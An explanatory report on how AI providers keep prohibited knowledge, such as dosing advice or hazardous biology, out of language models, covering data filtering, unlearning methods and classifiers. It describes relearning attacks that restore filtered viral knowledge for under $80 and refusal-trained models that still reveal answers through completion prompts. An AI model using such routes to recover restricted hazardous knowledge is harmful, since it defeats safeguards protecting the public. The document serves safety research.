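# Restricting prohibited knowledge in AI models with labelled data, unlabelled data or only a description

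## What does restricting prohibited knowledge mean, and what data can a provider have?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text, much of it from the internet. They pick up whatever that collection contains, which may include material that the provider has to keep from users. The provider is the organisation that trains a model or offers it to users and is responsible for what it produces. A prohibited topic is a body of knowledge that the provider wants the model not to have or not to reveal, such as a person's private data, the text of a copyrighted novel, or the methods for growing a dangerous virus. According to the International AI Safety Report (2026), several developers put extra safeguards on new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop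 biological or chemical weapons.

In an invented example, a company's general-purpose assistant must not give medical dosing advice, meaning how much of a medicine a person should take and how often. The assistant should still explain what a vaccine does, help with biology homework and tell a worried parent to ring a pharmacist. Researchers also use medicine as a stand-in for more dangerous subjects. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medical knowledge out of models while preserving knowledge of biology, a closely related subject. They chose medicine because the models they had the resources to train were too small to show measurable dangerous abilities. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used the same pair of subjects. Both teams have to assume that their findings about medicine will also apply to weapons.

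### The three data conditions

The company's options depend heavily on the data it has. Suppose it has 5,000 texts, and a pharmacist has marked each one as prohibited or permitted. A leaflet that tells adults to take two tablets every six hours is marked prohibited, and a passage on how the kidneys clear a drug is marked permitted. These texts are labelled examples. The permitted ones matter too, especially those that closely resemble prohibited ones, because they show where the prohibition ends.

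The company may instead have unlabelled examples, such as ten million web pages and old support chats. Some of them contain dosing tables, but nobody knows which. Or it may have no texts, only a sentence from its legal department: "The assistant must not tell a user how much of a medicine to take." This is the description-only condition. A topic name or a definition would also count as a description.

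A labelled example is a pair (x, y), where x is a text or a request and y is its label, 1 for prohibited and 0 for permitted. A provider with unlabelled data has x but not y. If it has only a description, it has a rule for working out y but no x to apply it to.

"Unlabelled" data can mean two things, and each requires different work from the provider. The first is a corpus that mixes prohibited and harmless texts, where the provider has to find the prohibited ones. Developers' training data is usually like this, and *Deep Ignorance* (2025) puts its size at hundreds of millions of documents or more. The second is a set of texts that the provider knows from their origin are all on the topic, but that nobody has graded for harm. WMDP, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, comes with texts of this kind. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) describes the biology texts to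 forget as research papers that WMDP's makers used to write the questions. The texts to keep are general biology papers, excluding those that matched keywords for the questions' topics. For cybersecurity, the makers used different keyword lists to select the code repositories to forget and those to keep. Our company's equivalent would be a collection of pharmacology journals. Treating the whole collection as prohibited would take little work, but it would restrict pharmacology as a whole rather than dosing advice specifically.

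A written rule has a different weakness, which is that it can leave the boundary unclear. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, point out that an instruction to forget bomb-making doesn't specify whether to block only step-by-step instructions or also broadly relevant chemistry. Similarly, the dosing rule doesn't specify whether it covers the daily maximum printed on a packet, the right amount for a dog, or a novel in which a nurse measures out morphine. Someone still has to decide such cases, whereas with labelled data the pharmacist has already decided whether each of the 5,000 examples is prohibited.

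Most providers have a mixture of labelled and unlabelled data. The method in *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by splitting the training data into texts confidently marked as prohibited, texts confidently marked as permitted, and an unlabelled remainder that holds the doubtful cases. A provider can also create labelled data. People can label a sample of the unlabelled texts, or a language model can write synthetic examples from a topic name, as in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025). This step is often unavoidable. Methods for making a trained model forget work in very different ways, but *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) observes that they all require someone to first identify the knowledge and represent it as data.

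That data usually consists of a forget set, with examples of what the model should not know, and a retain set, with examples of what it should still know. The provider then trains the model to do badly on the forget set and still do well on the retain set. Each set is a sample of something larger. *From Domains to Instances* (2026) separates requests to forget a whole domain, such as Harry Potter, from requests to forget one statement, such as a character's age. It also separates the real forget set, which contains only passages that appear word for word in the training data, from an ideal one that adds every text with the same information. For example, if the real set contained "Two tablets twice a day", the ideal set would also include "four tablets daily, half of them in the evening", because it gives the same dose.

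The idea of sorting the problem by what the provider can specify is older than most of this work. Kong and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Data Redaction from Pre-trained GANs*, studied image generators built from two competing networks, one that makes images and one that tries to tell them from real ones. They described what the generator must not produce in three ways:

- by a fixed set of examples;
- by a validity test that answers yes or no, as a compiler does when it accepts or rejects a piece of code;
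- by a classifier that gives each image a probability, with a threshold below which the image counts as forbidden.

Their scheme does not cover a written rule on its own, because a validity test and a classifier both require someone to have already turned the rule into a program.

### How a model learns, and where a provider can step in

A model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Most of these parameters are called weights. In training, the model is given some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss measures the model's error as the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. For example, when the text "the usual adult dose is" continues with "two", the loss is about 3.0 if the model gave "two" a probability of 0.05, and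 about 0.22 if it gave 0.8.

The gradient tells the training program, for each parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. The program then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is the parameters, L the loss, ∇L its gradient and η the step size. Training repeats this update across billions of tokens or more. One leaflet therefore changes a great many parameters, and many other texts change those same parameters, so nobody can find a dosing table inside a model and delete it as they could in a database.

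Pretraining is the first and by far the most expensive stage, in which the model is trained on a huge, varied collection of texts over weeks or months. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, for instance to make the model hold a conversation or decline certain requests. A classifier is a program, often a small model itself, that scores whether a text belongs to some category. A threshold turns the score into a yes or a no.

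The company can restrict prohibited knowledge at three points. Before or during pretraining, it can delete or mask prohibited text so that the model does not learn from it (data filtering), or let chosen data update only chosen parameters so that it can later delete what the model learned there (gradient routing). After training, it can teach the model to refuse, or use unlearning, which aims to make the model lose or stop using particular knowledge. When people use the model, the company can check its inputs and outputs without changing its weights.

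Rathi and Radford argue for acting early, because a capability is extremely hard to remove once the model has it. But acting early requires knowing what to prohibit before pretraining. If the legal department adds a rule after months of pretraining, it is too late to filter the data unless the company is willing to train again. A company that builds on another developer's finished model can't filter the pretraining data at all. A company that publishes its weights can't rely on its own checks, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without those checks, and the International AI Safety Report notes that nobody can recall such a model after release. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers who control every stage now tend to combine safeguards, so that one may work where another fails.

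### Removal, suppression and the model that never learned

If the assistant declines to name a dose, the knowledge may be gone from its weights (removal), or it may still be there but blocked from being expressed (suppression). The two can look the same from the outside.

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, distinguish similarly between removing the effect of training data from a model and suppressing content in its outputs. They warn that law and policy may require one when a method achieves the other. They count some methods that alter the model as suppression, along with filters placed around it, so a change to the weights is not evidence of removal. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, sort unlearning methods by whether their designers intended removal or suppression, then review findings that many methods meant to remove knowledge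 behave like suppression. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) adds a middle level, at which the knowledge is weaker inside the model but still present, and places most gradient-based methods at the lowest level, where only the visible behaviour changes. A relearning test helps to tell these cases apart by training the model further on the prohibited topic and measuring how much training it takes to bring the knowledge back. If training on a handful of leaflets restores fluent dosing advice, the knowledge was probably still in the model.

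Researchers usually define how much a restricted model *should* know by comparing it with a model that never trained on the topic. Let D be all the training data, A(D) the model that training on D produces, and S* every document in D that teaches dosing. The reference model is then A(D∖S*), trained on everything else. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) contrast this with A(D∖S), where the forget set S contains only the documents that somebody has found. Suppose the pharmacist marked 500 dosing leaflets and the training data held 10,000. A model retrained without the 500 would still learn dosing from the other 9,500. Triantafillou and colleagues call the goal of matching A(D∖S) untraining, and keep the word unlearning for matching A(D∖S*). The two goals coincide only when the forget set is complete, and they cite experiments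 in which methods designed for a complete set failed badly on a partial one.

The reference model never learned the prohibited knowledge, but it can still answer some prohibited questions correctly by guessing or by reasoning from what it does know. Yoon and colleagues therefore object to treating the lowest possible score on these questions as the best result. A model that refuses everything scores near zero, yet it behaves quite differently from the reference model.

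Deleting prohibited data may not stop a provider's model from producing prohibited output. Kong and Chaudhuri show this with a toy generator that learns a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but must produce nothing more than 1.5 from the mean, where about 13% of the curve lies. Deleting those points from a large sample and fitting a new bell curve to the rest reduces the standard deviation to about 0.74. Because the new curve also has tails, about 4% of what it generates still falls in the forbidden region. Similarly, a language model trained without any dosing tables might work out a dose from information about body weight and how quickly the body clears the drug.

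Retraining from scratch is also very expensive, and someone must decide what belongs in S*. Bogen and colleagues ask whether retraining without "Spiderman" means also leaving out photographs of people in Halloween costumes. They put "gold standard", the field's common name for retraining, in quotation marks for such reasons. Only a provider with complete labels can build the reference model exactly, and that provider needs the comparison least.

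### Precision and recall

Any method for finding prohibited text will flag some permitted items and miss some prohibited ones. Precision, the share of flagged items that are prohibited, measures the first kind of mistake. Recall, the share of prohibited items that are flagged, measures the second.

Suppose 10,000 documents in a hypothetical corpus of 1,000,000 are prohibited. A filter with 90% recall and 50% precision would catch 9,000 of them. Only half of the documents it flags are prohibited, so it would delete 18,000 in total.

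| | Deleted | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmless | 9,000 | 981,000 | 990,000 |
| Total | 18,000 | 982,000 | 1,000,000 |

The filter deletes 9,000 harmless documents and misses 1,000 prohibited ones. Accuracy is a poor measure of these errors, because a filter that deleted nothing would be right about 99% of the documents. The deleted harmless documents are under 1% of the harmless text, but they are unlikely to be a random sample of it. A dosing filter will mostly make mistakes on pharmacology and nursing textbooks, which the assistant needs for the questions it is still supposed to answer.

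Lowering the classifier's threshold flags more documents, which raises recall and usually lowers precision. Shilov and colleagues report that the classifier for hazardous biology in *Deep Ignorance* had 44% precision at 98% recall, and that filtering with it removed over 8% of the training data. At those rates, a filter on the invented corpus would miss 200 prohibited documents and delete about 12,500 harmless ones. Whether 800 fewer misses are worth deleting about 3,500 more harmless documents depends on how much a model can learn from the prohibited documents that remain. Shilov and colleagues worry that larger models, which learn more from each example, could pick up a dangerous capability from even a small number of them.

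Both measures require marked documents, and recall requires far more of them. The pharmacist can estimate precision by reading a few hundred flagged documents. To estimate recall, someone has to find prohibited documents without relying on the filter. A random sample of 1,000 documents from this corpus would contain only about ten prohibited ones, so each would shift the estimate by about ten percentage points. A company with only a written rule has no documents to sample, so it must collect or write test cases before it can estimate either measure.

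## How well does removing labelled material before training work?

To filter its training data, the company with the pharmacist's 5,000 marked texts would go through five steps:

1. Label a sample of texts. The 5,000 are a start, but the sample should cover every kind of text in the corpus, including forum posts and news stories as well as leaflets.
2. Train a classifier on the sample to recognise dosing advice.
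3. Choose a threshold, weighing missed dosing advice against lost pharmacology.
4. Run the classifier over the whole corpus, and either delete each document that scores above the threshold or mask the prohibited passages inside it.
5. Pretrain the model from scratch on the result, usually with extra text to make up for the deletions.

Researchers can tell whether a filter worked only by testing a pretrained model, and pretraining costs far more than everything before it. They therefore train fairly small models in pairs, one on the filtered corpus and one on the original, and compare them. Because the two models differ only in their data, any gap between them comes from the filter, apart from random variation between training runs.

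### Filtering whole documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They wanted the models to lack knowledge related to biological weapons, and measured that knowledge with WMDP's biology questions. Their labelled examples also came from WMDP and consisted of 24,453 papers to forget and 66,360 general biology papers to keep.

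Their filter has two stages, because running even a small classifier over more than 400 million documents takes a lot of computing. The first stage is a plain text search for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from the prohibited papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, stay in the corpus. A classifier then checks the rest. Since the labelled papers looked nothing like most web pages, the team had a language model rewrite some of them as lectures, articles and exams, and had another label about 75,000 web pages. The whole filter used less than 1% of the computing used to train a model.

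The team tried several combinations of the stages. The strictest had no classifier and deleted every document the keyword list flagged. It removed 8.42% of documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in the final part, a shorter run on 50 billion tokens with more scientific text. Adding the classifier in the final part reduced deletions there to 4.96%.

| Filter | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, options hidden | General benchmarks, average |
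|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keyword list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keyword list, with the classifier added in the final part | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Keyword list and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Guessing scores 25% on both tests of hazardous knowledge. For the multiple-choice test, the team dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. This mattered because always picking the longest option scores 46% on the full WMDP set. In the other test, the model is given only the question, and its answer is whichever option it assigns the highest probability per token. The filtered models scored about the same as guessing on this test, but on multiple choice they kept half or more of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Some of that remaining lead may come from skill at taking multiple-choice tests, which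 a biology filter wouldn't remove.

Removing the material hardly reduced general ability. The averages in the last column rose when the team used the classifier, but most of that rise came from one test, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage.

### What the filter's mistakes cost

Shilov and colleagues attributed the figures of 44% precision and 98% recall to a classifier, but *Deep Ignorance* reports them for the keyword list alone. The test set had about 30,300 documents, of which 10,800 were prohibited. At those rates, the list caught about 10,600 of the prohibited documents and missed about 190. It also flagged around 13,500 of the 19,500 harmless ones.

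The test set is a poor guide to how the list performs on the web, because the list had already flagged every web page in it. The test therefore can't show how many prohibited web pages the list misses. The 98% recall measures how well the list catches scientific papers and rewritten versions of them.

Precision on web pages seems to be much lower than 44%. A language model labelled the 75,000 flagged pages and marked only about 11% of them as prohibited. If those pages are typical, around 30 million of the roughly 34.5 million documents that the strictest filter deleted from the main corpus were harmless. Another of the team's runs also suggests low precision. With the classifier on and its threshold set at 0.5, the filter deleted 0.94% of the main corpus instead of 8.42%, or about one in nine of the documents that the list had flagged.

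Thirty million documents are over 7% of the corpus, and they are concentrated in a few subjects. The list includes "inactivated vaccine", "memory B cells" and "bioinformatics", so an ordinary article on how vaccines work could easily contain two of its terms. Yet the score on MMLU, a broad exam covering 57 subjects, fell only from 44.9% to 43.2% with the list alone. It was 44.8% when the classifier was used in the final part of training to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged. The team deliberately accepted extra deletions to miss fewer harmful documents, which looks reasonable given these scores. They caution, though, that losing so much text may affect a model in ways that standard benchmarks don't measure. A company whose assistant must still explain vaccines would need to test that subject directly, because an average over 57 subjects could hide a large drop in one.

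A better score on a labelled test set doesn't guarantee a better filter either. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that compared six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large Anthropic model working from written rules, did best on the test set, with an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 combines precision and recall into one number, with a maximum of 1). A much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples scored 0.94.

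Running the large model over a whole corpus took too much compute, so Chen and colleagues used the small one. They also tried a two-step filter that combined the two models, but it worked less well than the small model alone. Models pretrained on the two-step filter's output scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than models pretrained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suggest that their test documents, which a language model had written, differed too much from real pretraining data.

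Filtering with the small classifier alone lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on the harmless tests. The team describes this as a 33% reduction because the model's margin over guessing shrank from 8.7 percentage points to 5.8. The result is modest, but the unfiltered model already scored little better than guessing. Some of the remaining 5.8 points may come from questions that a model can answer from the options alone, which the team does not mention removing.

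### Filtering parts of documents

A document filter keeps or deletes whole documents, but many documents mix prohibited and harmless material. In the educational web text that Rathi and Radford used, about 77% of documents contained at least one medical token. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Deleting those documents would remove as much harmless text as medical text, and would leave scattered medical sentences in many of the remaining documents.

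They filtered individual tokens instead, which requires only a small change to the loss. If x₁, x₂, … are the tokens of a text, the model trains on

L = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where mₜ is 0 if the classifier has marked token t as prohibited and 1 otherwise. Ordinary pretraining is the case where every mₜ is 1. Setting mₜ to 0 is called loss masking. Suppose a web page reads "The kidneys clear this drug slowly, so adults take one tablet a day. Doctors check patients' kidneys first." With the words from "adults" to "day" masked, the model gets no practice at producing them. It still reads them, however, when it learns to predict the sentence about doctors, and it may pick up something about doses in the process.

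Token removal closes this gap by also replacing the prohibited tokens with a blank marker, so they never appear in the model's input. However, the blanks make the surrounding text less coherent.

Rathi and Radford compared token filtering with document filtering by training models with 521 million parameters at thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering damaged biology knowledge less than document filtering did. For our company, this would mean removing only the dosing table from the pharmacology page and keeping the rest.

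They then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering had a larger effect on larger models. They measured the effect by estimating how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as each filtered model did. At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model would need about one seven-thousandth as much computing as the filtered model had used with token removal, and about one thirtieth as much with document filtering.

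These ratios can be converted to model sizes. Rathi and Radford increased the amount of training text along with the size of the model, so computing grows roughly with the square of the size. On that basis, the 1.8-billion-parameter model knew about as much medicine as an unfiltered model with 20 million parameters after token removal, or 330 million after document filtering.

The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly and had no visible effect on other subjects. For open-ended health questions, the paper reports a tenfold drop in correct answers in one passage and a drop of up to twentyfold in another.

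Loss masking was about ten times less effective when Rathi and Radford started it 40% of the way through training instead of at the beginning. A company that adds a rule partway through pretraining would lose most of the benefit, even if the rest of the training data were clean. Small increases in the labels' error rate also weakened the filter considerably, although a stricter threshold made up for some of this in larger models.

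### Can a filtered model still refuse?

A model that hasn't learned a subject may still answer questions about it. Rathi and Radford asked their models how adults usually get botulism, a form of poisoning caused by bacteria. The model trained with loss masking answered that bullying, peer pressure and social media could all contribute. An assistant that similarly invented doses could be more dangerous than one that gave the correct ones, so the company would still want its filtered model to refuse such questions.

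Earlier research had found that models trained on less toxic language were worse at recognising it and harder to train to respond to it properly. Rathi and Radford checked whether the same problem occurred with medicine. They trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions while answering general ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds.

The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of general questions. Loss masking did slightly worse than no filtering. The document-filtered model learned to distinguish health questions from general ones poorly, and refused both almost equally often.

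Their explanation is that refusal is easy to learn when it only requires telling familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxic language is harder because it consists mostly of ordinary words, which the model has seen in other contexts. The explanation also implies that a filtered model will have trouble with distinctions within the filtered material. In a test on small models, those trained with token filtering could tell medical text from other text, but were much worse than the unfiltered model at telling neurology from infectious disease. If the company filtered out all of medicine, it could probably train the assistant to refuse all medical questions, but training it to refuse only some of them would be harder.

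*Deep Ignorance* distinguishes knowledge from propensities, meaning tendencies to behave in a certain way. Exact facts appear in a small share of documents, so a filter can remove most of their sources. Propensities such as rudeness, or willingness to go along with a harmful request, don't depend on any particular document. The team tested this on two 1.7-billion-parameter models from other researchers, one of which had been trained on data with toxic and harmful text filtered out. That model was only slightly harder than the unfiltered one to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and it was easier to manipulate with a prompt full of examples. The evidence is limited because the models were small, but it suggests that filtering is better suited to restricting knowledge, such as dosing advice, than behaviour, such as rudeness.

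### How hard is it to put the knowledge back?

If a provider publishes its model's weights, anyone can train the model further on whatever the provider left out. *Deep Ignorance* tested this by training its models on WMDP's prohibited papers for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. It compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of hazardous text. Earlier safeguards of this type had failed within a few hundred steps of further training. The filtered models resisted relearning for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the models with circuit breaking.

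A milder test, fine-tuning the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to weapons, gives better evidence of whether each method removed hazardous knowledge or only suppressed it. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working under this fine-tuning. The hazardous knowledge came back although nobody had taught it again, so it must still have been in the weights. The filtered models' scores on hazardous questions didn't change. A separate weakness is that these models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt.

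Rathi and Radford compared three kinds of data filtering against RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a model's internal activity on prohibited text towards random noise. They measured how many tokens of medical text each 1.8-billion-parameter model had to be trained on before it could predict such text as well as the unfiltered model. Token removal required 13 times as many tokens as RMU, loss masking 3 times as many, and document filtering only 1.5 times as many.

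That last figure is much less impressive than the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*, which also filtered whole documents. The two studies can't be compared directly because they used different model sizes, subjects and rival methods. Their filtering thresholds also differed, which probably matters. Rathi and Radford chose a threshold that balanced precision against recall, while *Deep Ignorance* deleted far more than it needed to. A stricter document filter leaves the model with less to build on when someone tries to restore the knowledge.

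### The protein study

In October 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published a study that is less encouraging about durability, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). The study used models that read proteins instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as letters, and a protein language model learns by filling in letters hidden during training. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein, but someone could misuse them to help design a more dangerous virus.

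The data for this study was unusually well labelled because a public database records which organism each protein comes from, so the team could identify viral proteins without a classifier. They pretrained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on about 50 million sequences and tested four filters of different widths. The narrowest removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11% of the data. The widest removed all viral proteins and any others that closely resembled them, or 4.8% of the data.

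As with text, filtering worked and had more effect on larger models. From the smallest to the largest unfiltered model, the correlation between predicted mutation effects in viral proteins and laboratory results rose by 0.196. It rose by only 0.071 in models trained without any viral proteins. For other proteins, the correlation rose almost equally in the two groups, by 0.232 and 0.231.

The effect varied widely between viruses, however, so the average is of little use to a provider worried about influenza. For the 3-billion-parameter model, about three quarters of the lost ability to predict viral sequences came from a single family, the retroviruses, which includes HIV. The unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, so filtering could reduce performance most there. Mutation predictions for the family that includes influenza hardly changed.

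Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the 434,907 viral sequences they had held back. This restored the lost performance at every model size, but slightly reduced performance on other proteins. The most expensive ability to restore was the 3-billion-parameter model's prediction of viral sequences, which took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a standard AI chip, or between $47 and $79 at $4 an hour.

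Fine-tuning a model like this is also routine in biology. Maiwald and colleagues built their models to the design of ESM-2, an existing family of protein models. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* counts 253 fine-tuned models among the 1,196 in its database, and ESM-2 is by far the most common starting point. Restoring viral knowledge would require the same skills. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations* (2025), which examined biological models that anyone can download, also emphasises the limits of leaving out data as a safeguard.

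### Why does durability seem to differ?

Filtering looks durable in *Deep Ignorance* but fragile in the protein study, even though the two attacks were about the same size. In the table below, the computing figure for text is estimated from the model's size and the number of tokens. An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations.

| | *Deep Ignorance* | Maiwald and colleagues, largest model |
|---|---|---|
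| Parameters | 6.9 billion | 3 billion |
| Training in the attack | 305 million tokens (full length of the test) | 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens (until recovery) |
| Computing | about 13 exaFLOPs | 14 to 24 exaFLOPs |
| Cost | about $50 | $47 to $79 |
| Attacker's data | 24,453 papers chosen by experts | 434,907 sequences from a public database |

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one full attack on a *Deep Ignorance* model would cost $50. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from what each team compared its result with. 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is many more than circuit breaking withstands, but $50 is very little money for anyone who might want a biological weapon. *Deep Ignorance* also notes that someone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could almost certainly run thousands.

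The protein attack also went on for longer than the text attack, which stopped after 305 million tokens. After that many tokens, the largest protein model was close to recovering on mutation effects but hadn't yet recovered its ability to predict viral sequences. Nobody knows how the filtered text models would have done after a billion tokens.

In practice, the most important difference is probably how easily an attacker can get training data. Viral protein sequences are free to download, so Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of finding them out of their estimate. WMDP's makers, by contrast, reported spending over $200,000 on their datasets and questions. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that finding good training material could be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than paying for computing, but adds that nobody has measured how much effort it would take to build a useful dataset of truly dangerous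 text. By this reasoning, filtering would do little to enforce a ban on dosing information once the weights were public, because an attacker could get the missing leaflets from any pharmacy's website.

It is also unclear whether filtering will become more or less durable as models grow. In the protein study, larger models needed a larger share of their original training tokens to recover, but Rathi and Radford found the opposite for text. Differences in training setup may explain part of the conflict. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same 315 billion tokens, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more text, so the same amount of relearning was a smaller share of the total. The compute needed for recovery in the protein study rose from about 4 exaFLOPs at 650 million parameters to at least 14 at 3 billion. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a real obstacle for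 much larger models, but $79 is far too low to be one.

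## How can labelled examples restrict a model that is already trained?

If the legal department adds its dosing rule after pretraining, it is too late to filter the pretraining data. The company can still use the pharmacist's marked texts to train the model further so that it stops producing doses, or to train a classifier that catches requests for them. The two methods need different kinds of label.

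| Method | What it changes | Labels it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation | The model's weights | Prohibited texts, or questions with their prohibited answers, plus permitted ones |
| Representation misdirection (RMU) | The weights of a few layers | Prohibited and permitted passages |
| Refusal training | The model's weights | Prohibited requests paired with a refusal, plus permitted requests with normal answers |
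| Classifier that alters the prompt | The model's input | Requests marked prohibited or permitted |
| Classifier that blocks phrases | The model's output | Marked requests, plus the prohibited answers |

The 5,000 texts would be enough for the first two rows. The other rows need user requests, and a request such as "can I have another one yet?" is worded very differently from a leaflet. Someone would have to collect and label such requests.

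### Making prohibited text less likely

Let F be the forget set and R the retain set. Let x be a prompt and a the text that follows it. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, minimises

L_F = E_F[log p_θ(a | x)]

where p_θ(a | x) is the probability that a model with parameters θ gives to a, and E_F means the average over the forget set. This is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed, so each step makes the prohibited text less likely. If the prompt is "the usual adult dose is" and the model's probability for "two" falls from 0.8 to 0.05, the loss falls from about −0.22 to −3.0.

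This loss has no lowest value, so training keeps lowering the dose's probability long after the dose has stopped appearing. At a probability of 0.0005, the loss is −7.6 and can still fall. In *ZeroUnlearn*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried gradient ascent on 1,000 facts in a model with 3 billion parameters, without a retain set. The average probability of the old answers fell from 22.1% to zero, but accuracy on related facts that the model should have kept also fell, from 20.6% to zero. The model could no longer write, and its perplexity, roughly the number of next words it is choosing between, rose from 13 to over 1,000.

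Providers therefore add a retain term:

L = L_F + λL_R

λ sets the weight of the retain term, L_R. This term can be the ordinary training loss on the retain set, so the model keeps training on permitted text. It can also be the KL divergence, which penalizes any difference between the new model's next-token probabilities and the original model's.

The choice of retain texts matters because gradient ascent makes every token of a prohibited text less likely, including the harmless ones. In "the usual adult dose is two", it lowers the probability of the words before "two" as well as that of "two" itself. Ren and colleagues describe research in which models lost less general ability when the retain texts had the same sentence structure as the forget texts, probably because the retain term then restored the probability of the shared words. For the company, "the usual adult heart rate is 60 to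 100" would be a more useful retain text than a page about football.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) changes the forget term so that the push fades as the model forgets:

L_F = −(2/β) E_F[log σ(−β log(p_θ(a | x) / p_θ₀(a | x)))]

Here θ₀ is the original model, which stays fixed, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The positive number β controls how quickly the updates weaken as the prohibited text becomes less likely. Let r be the ratio p_θ/p_θ₀, which measures how likely that text is now compared with before. Differentiating the loss gives the gradient-ascent update multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). At the start r is 1, so the two methods make the same update. With β = 1, the multiplier falls to 0.18 when the text is a tenth as likely as before, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely. The loss also cannot fall below zero. Providers usually add the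 same retain term as with gradient ascent.

NPO can also make a model forget too little. When Lin and colleagues used NPO to make a model forget 50 facts, the old answers still had an average probability of about 17%, whether they updated three layers or the whole model.

### Scrambling the model's internal state

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, ignores the model's answers and works on what happens inside it. As a model reads a passage, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, and later layers use those numbers to choose the next word. RMU minimises

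L = E_F‖h_θ(x) − cu‖² + αE_R‖h_θ(x) − h_θ₀(x)‖²

In this formula, x is a passage, h_θ(x) is the list of numbers the model produces at one chosen layer, and h_θ₀(x) is the list the original model produced there. The vector u is a random direction of length 1, fixed throughout training, and c sets how far along u the target lies. The double bars denote distance.

The first term, the forget term, moves the model's internal state on prohibited passages towards cu, a meaningless point, so the later layers receive little useful information. The retain term, weighted by α, keeps the internal state on permitted passages where it was. Neither term includes an answer, so the pharmacist only has to label each passage as prohibited or permitted.

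RMU needs careful tuning. Internal states get longer in deeper layers, so a target of fixed length c fits them badly. Ren and colleagues describe a later version that scales the target to the length of the original state.

### Training the model to refuse

Refusal training teaches the model to replace its answer to each prohibited request x with a refusal. It minimises −log p_θ("I don't know" | x), which is the ordinary training loss with "I don't know" as the target answer. The company would also train on permitted requests with normal answers, so that the assistant doesn't learn to refuse everything.

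Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, tested whether models trained to refuse a question would still reveal the answer in another format. They trained small models with 20 to 210 million parameters on 10,000 invented biographies and on questions about some of the people. They then trained the models to answer "I don't know" to questions about details such as a person's employer. When given the start of a biography instead of a question, the models still filled in the right details at least 98% of the time. Krishnan and colleagues think the models had only memorised the new phrase. An assistant trained this way might decline to tell a user how many tablets to take, but supply the number when asked to finish a leaflet.

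A related method trains the model on plausible wrong answers. This hides the gap in the model's knowledge, which may suit a privacy request but would be dangerous for dosing advice, because someone could follow a wrong dose.

### Classifiers that step in when a request arrives

A provider can also leave the weights alone and train a classifier on labelled requests, so that the system intervenes only when the classifier flags a request as prohibited. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) described an early version. A model turns each token of a prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding. When the classifier flagged a prompt, the system added noise to the first number in each list, so the model answered a garbled question. Liu and colleagues tuned the amount of noise until the answers scored about as they expected from a model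 that had never seen the forget set. Only the noise needed tuning, so the compute added by the method didn't grow with the size of the model, and they used it on 100 models of up to 236 billion parameters.

GUARD, a newer system, controls the answer instead of the question. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GUARD*, describe three steps:

1. A small classifier reads the model's own internal summary of the prompt and decides whether it asks for something in the forget set.
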